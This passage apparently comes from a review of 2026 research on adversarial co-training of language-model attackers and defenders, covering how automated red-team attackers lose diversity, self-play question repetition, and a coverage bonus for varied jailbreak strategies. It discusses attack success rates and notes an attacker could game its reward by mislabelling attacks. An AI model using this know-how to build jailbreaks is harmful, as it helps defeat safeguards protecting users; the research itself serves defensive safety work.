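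An attacker that uses a narrow range of attacks may leave gaps in the defender's training. After training against the 14-billion-parameter attacker, the defender gave harmful responses to 4.7% of prompts on HarmBench, a standard test, down from 18.8%. On DAN, a set of attacks unlike those in its training, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%, compared with 10.3% for a rival method. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow attacks may explain this weakness, but they didn't test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker.

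### Measuring the loss of variety

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) reproduced the narrowing in three co-training runs with different models. Each run had 12 rounds, and each round had two attacker updates followed by one defender update. The attacker's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that were not used in training. An encoder turned each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings were close together. If $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between attacks for request $b$ after $u$ updates, the measure is

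$$\text{diversity}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

The untrained attacker scores 1 by definition. A score of 0.6 means that attacks for the same request are on average 40% closer together than before training.

Diversity ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In one run, diversity rose to 1.66 before it fell, so a designer who checked only the early updates could have concluded that training was making the attacks more varied.

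Part of the fall in diversity came from longer attacks, which tend to be closer together under this measure. Among attacks of similar length, the final scores were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided to stop after seeing low diversity in all three runs, which may make the statistical intervals look too favourable. Because every run updated both models, the study couldn't show whether the changing defender caused the narrowing.

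### Freezing the defender

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, addressed that question with an experiment that had three arms. In one arm the attacker and defender both trained, in another the attacker trained against a frozen defender, and in the third both trained but the attacker's learning rate was halved. Each arm ran for 24 attacker iterations, or 12 rounds. In each iteration the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests and then updated once.

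The success figures in this table come from testing every attacker against the same untrained defender:

| Arm | Diversity at iteration 12 | Diversity at iteration 24 | Success at iteration 12 | Success at iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both train | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Both train, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The attacks narrowed sooner with a frozen defender, although freezing it should have reduced the narrowing if the contest between two learners were the cause. Diversity first fell below 0.75 at iteration 10 with the frozen defender and at iteration 16 when both models trained, but by iteration 24 it was almost the same in both setups.

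The half-rate arm narrowed least, mainly because its attacker had learned less. Tava also compared the arms when 50–60% of attacks succeeded. In that range, average diversity was 0.71 in the half-rate arm, 0.64 with the frozen defender and 0.87 when both models trained at the full rate. These averages are rough because each arm had only one to four measurements in the range, but they suggest that slower training delayed much of the attacker's narrowing.

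### How a small advantage takes over

Tava's records suggest how following the reward could make the attacks less varied. From the first iteration on, the average distance between successful attacks was 70–93% of the average across the full set. A new attack also succeeded about 13 percentage points more often if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. GRPO makes successful attacks more likely, so the next set would probably move towards the same patterns.

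In the arm where both models trained, attacks with the most common four-word opening succeeded 35% of the time in iterations 7–12, compared with 21% for the others. An advantage of this size is enough for one opening to make up most of the attacks if it lasts. Suppose a multiplicative-weights learner with a step size of 1 starts with 10% of its attacks in the better group. If the gap stays at 14 percentage points, that group makes up 85% of its attacks after about 28 updates. GRPO is a different algorithm, so this calculation doesn't predict its speed, but repeated small preferences can have the same effect. By iterations 21–24, the most common opening accounted for 83–88% of attacks when both models trained and 80–92% when the defender was frozen.

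The other attacks hadn't stopped working. In the last six iterations of the arm where both models trained, they still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for those with the common opening. If 85% of attacks have the common opening, the overall success rate is 60.5%. Treating all requests alike, the other attacks then have an average advantage of

$$\frac{0.52 - 0.605}{\sqrt{0.605 \times 0.395}} \approx -0.17.$$

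Tava measured average advantages between −0.12 and −0.18 for these attacks in iterations 17–21. The training therefore discourages attacks that succeed about half the time, because other attacks succeed slightly more often. Each discouraged attack could still reveal a weakness that the designer needs to fix.

A designer could also easily choose a misleading measure. Tava compared the three-word sequences in attacks for the same request, and their variety barely changed in any arm. Few attacks shared such sequences even at the start, so this measure couldn't detect the narrowing. Counting broad families of attacks could mislead too, because in one of the earlier runs the attacks spread more evenly across families while those within the same family became more alike.

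Tava largely ruled out two other explanations. The attacks selected for training were a representative sample, and diversity kept falling when the updates were small. Differences in length explained part of the fall, but after adjusting for them, final diversity was still 0.68 when both models trained, 0.57 with the frozen defender and 0.84 at half the learning rate.

### Does competition play any part?

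A frozen defender gives the attacker no incentive to vary its attacks, but a defender that quickly learned to refuse the most common attack could. Attacks narrowed more slowly when both models trained, which fits this idea, but other results suggest that the defender put little pressure on the attacker. Attacks that resembled earlier successes kept the same advantage immediately after a defender update, and 57–65% of attacks still succeeded against the current defender in the last four iterations. Each defender update was also small, with about 12 training steps on at most 64 successful attacks. The experiment therefore can't show whether a defender that learned faster would keep the attacks varied.

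The size of the delay is uncertain too, because each arm had only one run. The frozen and full-rate co-training arms had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their diversity differed by 0.16 by then. The three earlier co-training runs scored 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12, so the 0.891 in the table may exaggerate the benefit of a changing defender. At iteration 24 those runs scored 0.64, 0.60 and 0.62, all above the frozen arm's 0.519. Co-training could therefore have a small lasting benefit, although in a fresh sample from the new experiment, the frozen arm scored slightly higher than the co-trained one.

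Even so, the frozen arm shows that narrowing can occur without a second learner. The reward explanation is less certain, because Tava never changed the reward to see whether diversity recovered and didn't measure whether updates made particular successful attacks more likely. The paper is a preprint, and one classifier judged success without a human check. Tava planned the main comparisons only up to iteration 12, so all later results are exploratory, as are the analyses of possible causes. Tava also cites Mickel Liu and colleagues, who reported diverse attacks from self-play, so co-training doesn't always lead to narrowing.

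### Self-play that repeats itself

Narrowing also appears when the model that sets the challenges isn't trying to win. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, study self-play in which one model writes mathematics questions and another learns to solve them. To find questions of suitable difficulty, the solver answers each one several times. If $s$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the question-writer earns

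$$\min(s,\,1-s).$$

The question-writer earns the highest reward when half of the solver's attempts agree. It would earn little by making the solver give a different answer every time, so the two models aren't direct opponents.

An existing system, R-Zero, penalizes questions whose wording resembles others in the same batch. Li and colleagues found that repetition across batches rose during training, even though the falling penalty suggested that questions were becoming more varied. The share of new questions that a language model judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% at the first comparison to 84% at the last.

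Li and colleagues identify two reasons. The penalty ignores earlier batches, so a question-writer that repeated the same ten distinct questions in every batch would be penalized no more for repetition than one that kept finding new ones. The penalty also compares wording, so it misses differently worded problems that require the same reasoning. In one of their examples, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits requires the same calculation as one about cars and wheels.

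Their own method stores past questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. To compare reasoning instead of wording, it translates each question into a short program that solves it and measures how similar the programs are. With this method, the share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%, reversing the earlier trend.

The change also helped the solver. With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average score on seven mathematics tests peaked at 49.1 after three iterations and fell to 42.9 after five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. The new method reached 52.6 after five. It reached 49.6 without the memory component and 50.5 without the comparison of reasoning. Some of the memory component's benefit comes from practice on old questions, which it also includes.

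The study shows that repetition can occur without opposed rewards, and that the designer has to check more than one batch. Its measure of reasoning would be harder to use for attacks on a language model, which don't have solutions that translate neatly into programs.

### Paying for neglected kinds of attack

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards an attacker for using varied strategies. It combines 12 categories of harm with ten styles of attack to make a grid of 120 cells. Like quality-diversity search, it keeps an archive divided into cells, but its archive stores many successful attacks per cell and helps set the attacker's reward.

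The attacker names the cell that each new attack belongs to. The bonus depends on how much one more attack in that cell would raise the entropy $H$ of the archive $\mathcal A$:

$$R_{\text{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{H(\mathcal A \cup \{x\}) - H(\mathcal A)}{\max_b\,[H(\mathcal A \cup \{x_b\}) - H(\mathcal A)]}\right).$$

The denominator is the largest increase that an attack in any cell $b$ could produce. The full formula also adds a tiny constant there. Suppose an archive has four cells containing 50, 30, 20 and 0 attacks. A new attack gets a bonus of 1 in the empty cell, about 0.12 in the cell with 20 attacks, about 0.04 in the cell with 30, and 0 in the fullest cell. If every count were ten times larger, the bonus for the empty cell would still be 1, whereas an ordinary count-based bonus shrinks as visits accumulate.

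A successful attack earns the whole bonus and a failed one earns half. This encourages the attacker to keep trying cells where it hasn't yet succeeded, but it also rewards failing in a new way. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the defender doesn't lose what the attacker gains from the bonus.

The defender trains on both new attacks and old ones from the archive, to keep it from losing its resistance to earlier attacks as it learns to handle new ones. The system favours old attacks that seem likely to succeed, but sometimes retests those with uncertain success rates. It gives results less weight as they age because the defender keeps changing.

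Yu and colleagues compared their attacker with the one from MAGIC, an earlier co-training method. Over the last 15 training steps, their attacker used 106 of the 120 cells and MAGIC's used 55. But the entropy of its attacks was only slightly higher, at 3.457 ($\bar H$ = 0.72) compared with 3.382 ($\bar H$ = 0.71), out of a maximum of 4.787. The new attacker still concentrated heavily on some cells. The final archive was more even, with an $\bar H$ of 0.90, because it accumulated attacks from much more of the training.

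The labels add some uncertainty. The new attacker names its own cells, so it could earn a bonus by giving an old kind of attack a new label. Yu and colleagues try to limit this by first training the attacker on labelled examples and later checking its labels. They had to label the attacks from MAGIC's attacker afterwards, because it doesn't name its strategies.

The broader attacker was also more effective against four defenders it hadn't trained with. It succeeded on 67.7% of requests after 300 steps, up from 63.5% after 150. MAGIC's success rate fell from 43.9% to 14.3% over the same interval, below the untrained model's 33.5%. This suggests that co-training can make an attacker specialise in ways that don't work against other defenders, and testing it only against its usual opponent may not reveal the problem.

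The defender improved too. Against six automated attack methods that weren't part of its training, its average failure rate was 4 to 11 percentage points lower than MAGIC's defender's, depending on the underlying model. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the coverage bonus, since the new method also changes the attacker's preliminary training and trains the defender on old attacks.

The bonus can only encourage variety among the grid's cells, which all describe attacks in a single message. When Yu and colleagues tested their defender against attacks spread over several messages, at least one of ten attempts still succeeded for 79.1% of harmful requests, compared with 94.9% for the original model and 85.4% for MAGIC's defender.
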